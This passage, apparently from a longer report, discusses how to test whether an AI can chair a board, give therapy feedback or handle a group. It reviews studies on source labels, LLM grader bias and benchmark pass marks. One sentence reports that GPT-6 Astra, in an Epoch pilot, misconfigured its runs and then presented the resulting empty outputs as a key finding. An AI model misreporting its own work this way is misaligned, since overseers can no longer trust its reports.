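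*To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether hiding people's identities changes whom they choose as leader. It put 748 people into online groups of four, each with two men and two non-men. Members of 88 groups appeared under their own names, pronouns and avatars, while members of the other 99 had animal pseudonyms such as Bear or Cat.

The groups talked through a survival-at-sea exercise, and then each member rated their willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing became candidates, and the group elected one. Part of everyone's pay depended on the leader's score in the exercise. Because every member also did the exercise alone, the researchers knew who would have made the best leader.

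Men and non-men did about equally well alone, but groups elected a man 65% of the time when identities were visible and 55% of the time when members used pseudonyms. Only the first figure is clearly above 50%, and Qian and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms reduced the bias. But they tested each figure against 50% rather than against the other. The difference is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 24, so the pseudonyms may have had no effect on how often men won.

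The election results are further evidence that the pseudonyms helped. With identities visible, the elected leader scored on average 14.5% below the group's best member. About two-thirds of that loss came from groups that elected the other candidate when their best member was running. With pseudonyms, this part of the loss fell from 9.5 points to 4.2 as groups treated candidates differently. Members still knew their own identities, though, and the rest of the loss, which came from the best members not putting themselves forward strongly enough, did not fall. Men were also still keener to lead, averaging 6.4 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the others.

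Qian and colleagues then built a simulated copy of every group. A language model played each member, using that person's profile. It read the real group's conversation before nominating itself and voting. The table gives the share of groups that elected a man.

| Who voted | Identities visible | Pseudonyms |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 59% |
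| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 57% | 73% |

Human groups chose fewer male leaders under pseudonyms than when identities were visible, while the GPT and Claude groups chose more. A designer who tried out a test on simulated directors could therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong. With identities visible, Gemini came closest to the human result, choosing the same leader as the real group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. All three were their makers' newest small models in April 2025, and later models may behave differently.

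Qian and colleagues describe Claude's choices with visible identities as more meritocratic, because its elected leaders scored only 2% below the best member. However, the simulated members had done the exercise themselves, and in 82 of the 88 groups at least two tied for the best score, which happened in far fewer human groups. These ties made it hard for Claude's voters to choose badly.

### Statements that need standing

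Nobody has to believe "The meeting is closed" for it to work. The right person has to say it. J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, pointed out that in saying some things people are doing something rather than describing it. "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet, if somebody accepts. "I name this ship" names one. He called such utterances performatives and gave six conditions for them to go smoothly, which in plainer words are these:

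1. People accept a procedure in which saying certain words has a certain effect.
2. The speaker and the circumstances are right for it.
3. Everyone carries it out correctly.
4. Everyone carries it out completely.
5. The speaker has the thoughts or intentions that the procedure calls for.
6. Those involved behave accordingly afterwards.

If any of Austin's first four conditions fails, the act misfires and has no effect. Austin imagines someone who smashes the bottle on a new ship and names it the *Mr. Stalin*, although nobody had chosen him to name it. The ship still has no name, however well he spoke. A new employee who announces that the board meeting is closed fails the second condition in the same way, because she lacks standing, the recognised right to perform an act by speaking.

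If only the fifth or sixth condition fails, the act counts but the speaker has abused it. Someone who promises the figures by Friday and has no intention of sending them has still made a promise. Austin rejects the view that a promise is really an inward act, because it would let the promiser escape by saying he never meant it. He holds that "our word is our bond". A speaker's standing is therefore connected to accountability. The directors can hold a human chair to her promise next month, but if the company replaces its AI on Thursday, somebody has to decide whether the new model owes them the figures.

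A statement's wording doesn't always show whether it is an order, an opinion or something else. Austin notes that "go" can be an order, advice or a plea, and that "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or just a description of the scenery. "I think we should stop this project" is ambiguous in the same way. The managers may take it as an instruction when the chair says it and as an opinion when the new employee does, even if they agree with both. An experimenter should therefore ask listeners whether they agree and, separately, what they would do next.

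Austin also draws a rough distinction between a person who lacks the right appointment and a thing of the wrong kind altogether. A clergyman who baptises the wrong baby is at least a clergyman, but a horse that an emperor appoints as consul is the wrong kind of thing to hold the office. In an exercise with an invented company, an AI chair has the first kind of problem, which the directors can solve by agreeing to let it preside. Where company law admits only people as directors, the AI's position is closer to the horse's.

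Nobody in the student house holds a position of authority, so Tom cannot end his quarrel with Priya by declaring it closed. Austin gives the example of a desert island, where one castaway tells another to pick up wood and the other replies, "I don't take orders from you". A ship's captain has authority at sea, but on the island authority depends on whether the others accept it.

A person with the authority to make a decision can still make a bad one. When a cricket umpire wrongly gives a batsman out, the batsman is still out. A chair has the authority to close a meeting, even if the operations director was just about to mention a failing saw. Evaluators should score whether a ruling took effect separately from whether it was a good one.

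### What a test of ability should leave out

Suppose an AI chairing a board meeting closes the agenda item on benches, and the directors carry on talking. They may be prejudiced against machines, they may have noticed that this AI cuts discussions short, or they may never have accepted that it had the authority to close an item.

Standing is the easiest of these to deal with. A human chair gets hers by being appointed, which takes no skill during the meeting, so the designer should give the AI the same powers and have the directors agree to them beforehand. A company thinking of buying the system does need to know whether real directors and the law would allow it those powers, but that is a fact about boards and the law, not about how well the AI runs a meeting. In the student house, by contrast, people have to earn their authority, so a designer who tells the housemates to follow the AI's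 suggestions has done the hardest part of the AI's job for it.

A test comparing an AI chair with a human one should mostly let directors respond to reasonable evidence about each. If the AI misreads a figure in the first item and the directors trust it less by the third, that should count against it, as it would against a human chair. Whether to count what directors know before the meeting is more debatable. An experienced chair has spent years earning her reputation, so it seems unfair to exclude it, but it can also make up for running a meeting badly. To find out who runs meetings better, the designer should tell directors the same kinds of things about both chairs, such as their past results and who would profit from their success. To predict what would happen if the company appointed one of them, the designer should let the directors take reputation into account.

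Directors have some reason to trust a human chair because she could lose her post over a bad decision. An AI has no post to lose, so the test needs an artificial way to make accountability equal. Its designer could name one person who will answer for the result under either chair. The directors may then be trusting that person rather than the chair, but at least this will be true in both halves of the test.

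One argument for removing prejudice from the test is that if directors would reject anything the AI said, their refusal is no evidence about what it did say. But human chairs face prejudice too, and overcoming it takes skill, so there is also an argument for keeping it. A woman who gets good decisions out of directors who would rather listen to a man has shown a skill that most chairs never need. If the designer shields only the AI from prejudice, the comparison will favour the AI. A test of ability should therefore shield both the AI and the human chair. A second test could give each of them a sceptical board and count how many directors they persuade, since persuasion is part of the job.

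The designer has to change the conditions rather than simply ask the directors why they ignored the chair. Fricker argues that shared stereotypes can control what people do even when they don't believe them, so a prejudiced director may sincerely deny being prejudiced. In this invented example, boards are chosen at random to see the AI's record or not, and to agree its powers in advance or not. The figures are the share of the AI's rulings that directors follow.

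| | Record not shown | Record shown |
|---|---|---|
| Powers not agreed | 50% | 60% |
| Powers agreed | 65% | 75% |

Showing directors the AI chair's record raises the share of its rulings they follow by 10 percentage points, and agreeing its powers adds another 15. If directors follow 80% of a human chair's rulings when they know her record and have agreed her powers, the AI is still 5 points behind. Detecting a gap that small would take more than 1,000 rulings by each chair, and even more because rulings in the same meeting are not independent.

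Those last 5 points could come from prejudice or from the AI's rulings being worse. To tell which, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only who the directors think is speaking.

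## Separating what the AI says from who people think is speaking

Suppose the furniture maker's board meets by text message, so that nobody can see or hear the chair. A person chairs half of the meetings and an AI chairs the rest. Researchers tell the directors that the chair is human in half of each set, and that it is an AI in the other half. This crossed design varies the true source of the words separately from the label, which is what listeners are told about who is speaking. The table gives invented figures for the share of rulings that directors follow.

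| | Directors told "human" | Directors told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human chair | 80% | 70% |
| AI chair | 85% | 75% |

The effect of the source is the difference between the rows. Averaged over both labels, directors follow 80% of the AI's rulings and 75% of the human's, so the AI's words raise the rate by 5 points. The effect of the label is the difference between the columns. Directors follow 82.5% of rulings labeled human and 72.5% of those labeled AI, so the AI label lowers the rate by 10 points.

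The two effects interact if the AI label reduces the share of rulings that directors follow more for one chair than for the other. Here it reduces the share by 10 points for both, so the interaction is zero. If directors followed only 65% of the AI's rulings when it was labelled as an AI, the label would reduce the share by 20 points for the AI and 10 for the human, and the interaction would be −10. That could happen if the AI phrased things slightly oddly and directors overlooked it until they were told the chair was an AI.

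A test with only true labels would fill just two of the cells, the 80% and the 75%. The AI would appear 5 points behind, although its rulings are better. The gap between those two cells is always the effect of the source plus the effect of the label (here 5 − 10 = −5), so such a test cannot separate the two effects.

The design needs a lot of participants. If the cells are equal in size, the margin of error on the interaction is twice that on either of the other effects, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many people.

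### A trial that misled its patients

Researchers in Stockholm have used the crossed design with patients. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety, a strong fear of being judged by others, to six groups of about 44. Five groups took the same nine-week online CBT course, and the sixth was put on a waiting list.

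Four of the five treated groups also got written feedback on their homework about once a week. An AI wrote the feedback for two of these groups, and a therapist wrote it for the other two. The researchers told one group in each pair the truth about who wrote it and misled the other. The fifth group took the course without feedback.

OpenAI models drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist read every message before it was sent but never changed one. Thirteen therapists, ten of them students in their final term of clinical training, wrote the rest of the feedback. The therapists did not know which of their patients thought an AI was writing to them.

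Before the trial, applicants rated how credible the treatment would be with feedback from a human and with feedback from an AI. Of them, 74% rated it more credible with a human and 14% with an AI.

The main measure was a questionnaire about fear and avoidance of social situations, scored from 0 to 68. Patients averaged about 40 at the start. By the end, they averaged 28.2 with AI feedback and 24.2 with therapists' feedback. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) gives the therapist figure as about 26, probably because someone subtracted the average improvement among patients who answered both questionnaires (14.2) from the starting average (40.4).

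Only 48 of the 88 patients with each kind of feedback filled in the final questionnaire, so the researchers also used everyone's weekly scores in their main estimates. This narrowed the difference between the two sources. In this table, a positive number means more anxiety.

| Effect on the final score | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback instead of human | +1.1 | −3.7 to +5.9 |
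| AI label instead of human | −0.7 | −5.5 to +4.1 |
| Interaction | −0.3 | −9.9 to +9.3 |

All three estimates are close to zero, but the intervals are wide, and the one for the interaction is twice as wide as the others. The AI's patients could have ended up 5.9 points worse off, which is more than the trial's non-inferiority margin of 3.3 points, so the trial did not show that AI feedback was no worse than a therapist's. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026), the researchers had planned to recruit 480 people. They stopped at 263, so even an AI as good as a therapist had only a 50% to 60% chance of meeting the margin.

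Patients who got no feedback did just as well, finishing at 24.4 compared with 26.2 for the four feedback groups together. The course itself clearly worked, since treated patients ended 13.6 points below the waiting list. But if the feedback added nothing, the four feedback groups would have similar results regardless of who wrote it or who the patients thought had written it. Only 20 of the 44 people without feedback answered the final questionnaire, so the trial may have missed a benefit from feedback.

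The trial is also only indirect evidence about curing depression. It excluded people with severe depression, and the average PHQ-9 score at the start was 8.8, below the usual cut-off for major depression. The average fell to about 6 with either kind of feedback. The trial did not test an AI working alone, because the psychologist made checks, although these led to no changes.

Senior researcher Per Carlbring concluded that people's expectations may be a bigger barrier to using AI in treatment than how well it works. The results are compatible with that, but too imprecise to establish it. Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI, and the team registered the trial seven months after recruitment began. He told the university that a larger study would come next.

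### How many believed the label

At the end of treatment, patients rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). These are the averages for the 92 who answered.

| | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 58 | 30 |
| AI feedback | 35 | 22 |

Patients who got AI feedback labelled as human leaned towards thinking it came from an AI. Only patients who had a therapist and were told so leaned towards thinking it came from a human, and only slightly. Overall, the human label raised patients' belief that the feedback came from a human by about 20 points out of 100, so the trial mostly compared patients who somewhat suspected a machine with patients who suspected one more strongly. If symptoms respond in proportion to belief, the trial measured only about a fifth of the effect the labels would have if patients fully believed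 them.

The patients had good reason to be suspicious, because the consent form warned them that the researchers might mislead them and the recruitment material mentioned AI. Some may also have inferred from a disappointing nine weeks that a machine must have been responsible.

Others suspected nothing. Carlbring said that some people who received AI feedback wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well, and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

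### Experiments in which the label mattered

Most experiments on AI and empathy measure how people judge a message rather than whether they recover from an illness. People usually rate AI's messages highly when they don't know who wrote them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Desmond Ong and colleagues, which found that people rated AI's text about half a standard deviation more empathic than human text (*g* = 0.54). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong's group calls this the "AI advantage" and uses "AI penalty" for the drop in ratings when people learn that the text came from AI.

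In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who participants were told wrote it. Participants received a message from an AI or an untrained person, labelled truthfully or falsely. The AI's messages made them feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. Wakslak said in a University of Southern California announcement (USC, 2024) that the two effects were similar in size and "essentially cancel each other out". With truthful labels, then, the AI's messages would make people feel about as heard as the humans' messages.

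*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers varied only the label. Participants found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They also rated a reply lower if they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it, though nobody had suggested this to them. A student's plan to repeat the first study, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, gives the size of the label's effect on empathy as *d* = 0.34.

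The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Perceived effort may explain this. A friend gives up time to listen and a chatbot doesn't, so people value the friend's sympathy more, even if the words are the same. Nautilus reports that in another of the group's experiments, 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human's reply.

People may rate an AI's text lower even when they know a human is in charge of it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 people read medical advice labelled as the work of a human, an AI or a human with an AI. They rated advice as more reliable under the human label than under the AI label (*d* = 0.28), and the joint label did no better than the AI label. An accurate label for the Stockholm feedback, such as "written by an AI and checked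 by a psychologist", might therefore have put patients off as much as "AI" alone.

The penalty is not always so clear. In Festor, Snels and Kleinberg's *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 641 people read advice to a friend facing a break-up. People had written half the texts and GPT-4 the other half. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how satisfied they would be with the advice.

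| | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's advice | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| AI's advice | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Without the middle column, the AI's advice averages 4.02 and the humans' 3.58, a difference of 0.44 points. The AI label lowers the average by only 0.17 points, which did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. The participants were also judging advice meant for somebody else, whereas Yin's and Rubin's participants had described their own troubles. Whether anyone cares probably matters more to people when the troubles are their own.

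Festor and colleagues excluded 288 other people, nearly a third of those who took part, because they misremembered the label or its absence despite three reminders. Many people will presumably overlook a label in ordinary life too.

### Disliking the speaker and changing one's mind

In persuasion experiments, researchers can measure both what people think of the speaker and whether those people change their minds, and the two results can differ. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants talked with a language model that was labeled as either a human or an AI. They found the supposed AI less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation, and more of a threat to their freedom. The chatbots still reduced the beliefs, "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", as the rest of the title puts it.

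PsyPost describes a study in which an AI label on political messages did not stop people from believing them. The messages shifted views of the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average.

Labels did affect belief in an experiment with news headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label made 4,976 British and American participants think headlines were less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants took the label to mean that an AI had done everything. A headline gives readers little else to judge, whereas a message that argues for a policy also gives them an argument.

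### Why the Stockholm trial found no label effect

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small to detect a label effect. Rubin's first study found an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, which would be about 3.8 points on the Stockholm scale. The trial's interval extends to 4.1 points, so the two results do not contradict each other.

There are also reasons to expect that who people think is speaking affects their symptoms less than their ratings. Asking people how empathic a reply was invites them to think about who sent it, unlike asking whether they avoided a party last week. A patient can think less of encouragement because it came from a machine, but still go to the party and find that nobody stares.

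The label may also matter less over time. Someone who reads a single message knows little about its author beyond the label, but a patient has plenty of other evidence after nine weeks. This may happen even within one conversation. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions research in which people benefited from confiding in a partner for 25 minutes, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

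The label may also have its main effect before treatment starts. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most experiments assign people to a human or an AI, whereas in ordinary life people choose. In the Stockholm trial, 49% of participants would have preferred feedback from a human and 13% from an AI, even though all of them had agreed to join knowing they might get either. People who would refuse an AI therapist stayed away, so the trial could not measure how the label would affect them. A health service that told patients their therapist was an AI would have to count those who declined.

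### Graders who know the author

A label can influence the experts who score a therapy session or a board meeting, as well as the patients and directors. The experts may know, or think they know, which transcripts came from a machine.

In *Exercises in Style*, the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite the story in 30 of these styles. Graders (556 people and 13 AI models) saw Queneau's version and GPT-4's side by side and chose the one that better fitted the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's.

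| | No authors shown | True authors | Authors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People who didn't know who had written what chose GPT-4 slightly more often than Queneau. Swapping the authors' names changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' by 34.3. These figures overstate the effect of one label on one text, because each swap helps one passage and harms the other. Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the AI models' preference, since the preference was about as strong when the labels were "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI".

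An evaluator therefore can't remove the bias by replacing human graders with AI ones. Those 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are affected too. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), the economist Sergey Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing quality of four of his own texts out of 10. He changed only the filename, which named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a person or nobody, and collected 10,944 marks.

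On average, a filename that named an AI lowered GPT's marks by 0.09 and Gemini's by 0.20 and raised Claude's by 0.12, compared with no name or Popov's own first name. These averages are small, but the effects on some texts were larger. Claude gave a piece about junior chess in Wales 0.77 more when the filename named a rival AI than when it named nobody. All the marks fell between 2.5 and 6.8, so a difference of that size could easily change the order of two candidates. Subtracting a grader's average bias would not fix such errors, because the bias changes from text to text.

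Ratings can also depend on which AI the label names. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the most common pattern was for a model to raise its score for text labelled as its own and lower it for text labelled as another model's, regardless of who wrote it. A company that uses its own model to grade its own AI chair should at least keep the names off the transcripts.

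Other information in a label, such as nationality, can affect the score far more than whether the label says "human" or "AI". *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports an experiment in which four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on subjects such as health care and the war in Ukraine. Each model rated every statement without a source and under nine attributions. Attributing a statement to an AI changed average agreement by less than 1 percentage point, but attributing it to "a person from China" lowered the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 points overall and by 24 on international politics.

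In one case, DeepSeek agreed 85% with an argument for Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. It explained that someone from China would be expected to hold the opposite view. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether a statement suited its supposed author. An AI grader could make a similar mistake when assessing a board meeting, for example by marking down a blunt remark from the chair because it believes the chair is a woman.

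These findings cast some doubt on the INSEAD experiment. If its assessors knew which board was made of chatbots, knowing this could have raised or lowered the scores they gave it.

To limit the problem, an evaluator should remove names, job titles and revealing filenames before grading, though the writing style may still reveal who wrote the text. An evaluator using an AI grader can also have it mark each transcript in two separate conversations, once labeled as a human's work and once as an AI's, and average the marks. Every transcript then gets the same mixture of labels, so no candidate benefits from a more favorable label. A human grader would remember the transcript, so the two marks would have to come from different groups of people.

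### A blind test or a disclosed one

A blind test measures what the words achieve on their own, while a disclosed test measures what happens when people know who is speaking, as they would if a company sold the system honestly. The two tests can produce different winners. *Revealing the source* (Jain, Pareek and Carlbring, 2024) had people rate answers to emotional problems twice, first without knowing who wrote them and then knowing. ChatGPT beat the humans on authenticity in the first round but lost to them in the second, though it kept its lead on professionalism. Because the same people rated the answers both times, some of the change could have come from second thoughts.

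Patients might benefit from a false label, but no company could honestly sell a system that relied on one. The reason to mislead people is to learn how much a label matters. Before the Stockholm team did so, an ethics authority approved the plan and the patients agreed that the researchers might mislead them. All of the patients could learn the truth afterwards, but only about one in five wanted to. Some of those who had been misled presumably still believe that a therapist wrote to them, or that a therapist's work came from a machine.

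Deception would be harder to defend in a trial of an AI that treats depression on its own. A patient who thinks she is writing to a person may confide things she wouldn't tell a company's software, and she may count on that person to notice if she is in danger. In Stockholm, a psychologist at least read the messages that the AI sent to patients, but if the therapist were fully automated, no person would be there to notice.

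Researchers can learn most of what is useful without lying to anyone. As before, half of the patients get the AI and half get a human therapist. The researchers tell half of each group which one they have. They tell everyone else that the therapist may be a human or an AI, and that the patients will find out which at the end.

This design produces two comparisons, one blind and one disclosed. In Festor and colleagues' data, the AI's advice scored 0.48 points higher than the humans' without labels (4.08 − 3.60) and 0.27 points higher with true labels (3.91 − 3.64). Disclosure cut the lead by 0.21 points, or nearly half, though with differences this small some of that could be chance. The design doesn't test how people would respond if they wrongly believed that an AI was human. Psychologists may want to know that, but it isn't needed to decide whether an AI can do the job.

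People in the blind half will guess whether a person or an AI is speaking, and the researchers should ask for their guesses early, before the results can influence them. If most people guess correctly, the blind comparison is effectively a second disclosed one. How people treat unlabelled text may also change. Festor's participants rated it almost the same as text labelled as human, but as AI writes more of what people read, they may start to assume that unlabelled text came from a machine.

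Blinding is less practical for the other two tests. An AI could chair a blind meeting of an invented company by text, but that would remove the glances and interruptions a chair has to manage. Directors of a real company have to know who is chairing. In the student house, Priya might spend months confiding in a housemate's friend who turned out to be software, so any blind test should be a short online exercise in which everyone knows that one member may be an AI. In the months-long test, participants should be told who the AI is.

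Where both tests are possible, evaluators should report both results, because either one alone can mislead. If an AI chair matches a human in the blind test but does worse in the disclosed one, it runs meetings well but directors don't trust it, which a published record might fix. The opposite result would be more worrying, because it would mean that directors follow the AI on the assumption that a machine must have found something in the figures. They may stop after its first expensive mistake.

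## Setting the pass mark, and why the benchmark is hard to specify

As in a therapy trial, the designer of a board test has to write everything down before the first meeting, including the result that would count as a pass.

### A specification for the board test

The table sets out one version of the board test. Other designers could reasonably change almost any line, but only before the test begins.

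| Item | What the designer fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the AI and its harness, with no changes during the test and no help from its makers |
| Task | Write the agenda for an invented company's board, chair a two-hour meeting, approve the minutes and chase the managers for five working days |
| Case | Each director knows one reason for the right decision that nobody else has heard, and one director gains by hiding his |
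| People | 190 boards of six experienced directors, with former managers playing the company's managers |
| Comparison group | 95 professional chairs, who get three paid days to prepare and take two boards each |
| Duration | Each board meets twice, four weeks apart, once under the AI and once under a human, with a different case each time and the order chosen at random |
| Label | Directors know which chair they have, see the same kinds of facts about both and agree the same powers for both |
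| Measures | A meeting succeeds if the board makes the right decision, at least five of the six directors separately describe it the same way, and the managers finish the first agreed action within five days |
| Conduct | Two auditors check everything the chair said or wrote for lies, leaked confidences and orders beyond the chair's powers |
| Pass mark | The whole 95% confidence interval for the AI's success rate minus the humans' lies above −10 points, and the auditors find serious breaches in no more of the AI's meetings than of the humans' |

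The number of boards comes from the formula for a non-inferiority trial, adjusted because each board meets under both chairs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / *m*²

Here *p* is the success rate expected under either chair, *r* is the correlation between a board's two results and *m* is the margin. If *p* is 60%, *r* is 0.5 and *m* is 10 points, *n* is about 189, or 190 if every human chair has two boards. That gives a margin of error of about 7 points, so the AI must finish within about 3 points of the human chairs to pass.

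At $500 per director per meeting, the directors alone would cost $1.14 million. A designer who could afford only 20 boards would need a margin of 31 points to give an equally good AI the same chance of passing. If human chairs succeeded in 60% of meetings, an AI that succeeded in only 30% would be within that margin. The pass mark therefore depends partly on the budget, and readers need to know the margin to interpret a claim that an AI is "no worse than human chairs".

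### Good marks and acceptable work

The same work can pass or fail depending on the pass mark. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant useful without any edits and 9 meant superior. Models from late 2025 reached a 7 in about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9 never exceeded 50%. Newer models would presumably reach both scores more often, but someone would still have to decide which score counts as a pass.

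One way to choose is to ask experts. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a test of professional work for which OpenAI recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks that would take a human expert four to seven hours. AI systems and other experts did the tasks, and a third group of experts graded the results without knowing which were which. This is a fair way to compare the quality of the work, but the graders didn't have to use any of it.

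An employer does have to use the work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave AI systems some of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff. In October 2026 the best two systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented those empty runs as a key finding about the models.

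In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a follow-up from November, Hong (2026) reports that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

The board specification follows the employer's approach and gives no partial credit. If a board meets to decide whether to shut a factory, a chair who sends out good papers and shares the speaking time fairly has done much of the job, but still fails if the meeting ends without a decision.

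Epoch is only one employer, and its October round had just 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Dropping such tasks makes sense for an employer who wants to know which work still needs people. But a test of human-level ability has to keep the tasks that AI can already do, because no AI could pass a test that dropped each task as soon as an AI mastered it.

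### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most benchmarks report how often a system succeeds on a single try, which can hide how unreliable it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three slightly altered versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they answered all four versions correctly four times each in an average of 85.8% of the families.

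Small differences between models became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind under this stricter rule.

If a model's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, its chance of 16 correct answers would be its single-try rate raised to the 16th power. For GPT-6.2 Astra, whose single-try rate was 97.8%, that gives 70%. It achieved 92.4% because its mistakes fell mostly on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Consistent failures like these are easier to manage than random ones. If an AI therapist always misreads sarcasm, a clinic can discover this and warn patients. If it misses one hint of suicide in fifty at random, the clinic has no pattern to look for.

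Miscounting objects accounted for 23% of the wrong answers, which is awkward for a chair who has to count raised hands.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. They answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, even after Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of four people could answer. Each person answered a question only once, so nobody knows how often one person would get all 16 right. If people's mistakes were independent, the figure would be about 21%. In the board test, each human chair takes two boards, which would give at least a rough idea of how often a chair who succeeds once succeeds again.

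Too much consistency is a fault in simulated participants, because real people, including directors, sometimes change their answer when a question is reworded. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people give the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models tested did so 100% of the time.

### Combining the three tests

An AI that is really as good as the human chairs has an 80% chance of passing the board test. If the therapy and group tests each give it the same chance, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all three is

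0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

An AI that was human-level at all three would therefore fail at least one test almost half the time. For it to have an 80% chance of passing all three, each test would need to give it about a 93% chance, which takes about 50% more participants. The board test would need about 280 boards.

A designer could avoid this by averaging the three scores, but an average hides weaknesses. In this invented example, the human comparison group scores 70 on each test.

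| | Treating depression | Chairing a board | Handling a group | Average | At least 70 on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | Yes |
| Uneven system | 95 | 95 | 30 | 73 | No |

The uneven system has the higher average, but a shared house would be much better off with an ordinary adult. An average makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, but performing brilliantly in a board meeting doesn't help Priya and Tom. A company that says its AI can do the full range of human work is claiming all three abilities, so the AI should have to pass all three tests. The evaluators should also publish each result separately, because an AI that narrowly missed one mark and an AI that was hopeless at everything would both have "failed".

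### Where the specification breaks

The first weakness is construct validity. The board test measures how well someone chairs an invented company for directors who are paid to attend, which may differ from chairing a real one. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), Amelia Hardy of Stanford University said of AGI tests, "It's really hard to know that we're measuring [what] we care about."

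The designer can at least check the test for signs of flaws. Professional chairs should beat students who have read one book about meetings, and chairs whose real boards work well should beat chairs whose real boards don't. If neither is true, the test measures something else, perhaps a talent for puzzles. Even if both are true, an AI might pass in a way no human chair would, such as by exploiting a habit of the people who write the cases. Each case also includes only the organisational difficulties its writer thought of, and real companies present others.

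The answer key is weak because the case has a right decision only if every reason carries equal weight. An experienced director may think that one reason, such as the loyalty of the workers at the old factory, outweighs three others. If she persuades the board, a good meeting will count as a failure.

To reduce this risk, the designer could show all the facts to 30 experienced directors who aren't in the test and keep the case only if at least 27 reach the same decision. But this removes the cases on which sensible people disagree, which are the ones that most need a good chair. For those cases, the designer has to rely on the owners' aims instead, as with the family company's reserves.

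Some results are known only long after the test ends. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas and planned a service to tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects cities were about to fund. Mollick says he would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the business would succeed, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them little in return.

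Having the chair chase managers for five days is a compromise between judging the plan and waiting a year for the profits. The designer can test this compromise by following some real boards with human chairs. If the boards that finish their first action within five days are usually those whose decisions still stand after ninety days, the early measure is useful. The designer would have to repeat the check with AI chairs once companies used them, since an AI might be good at getting the first action finished but fail to follow up on the other nine.

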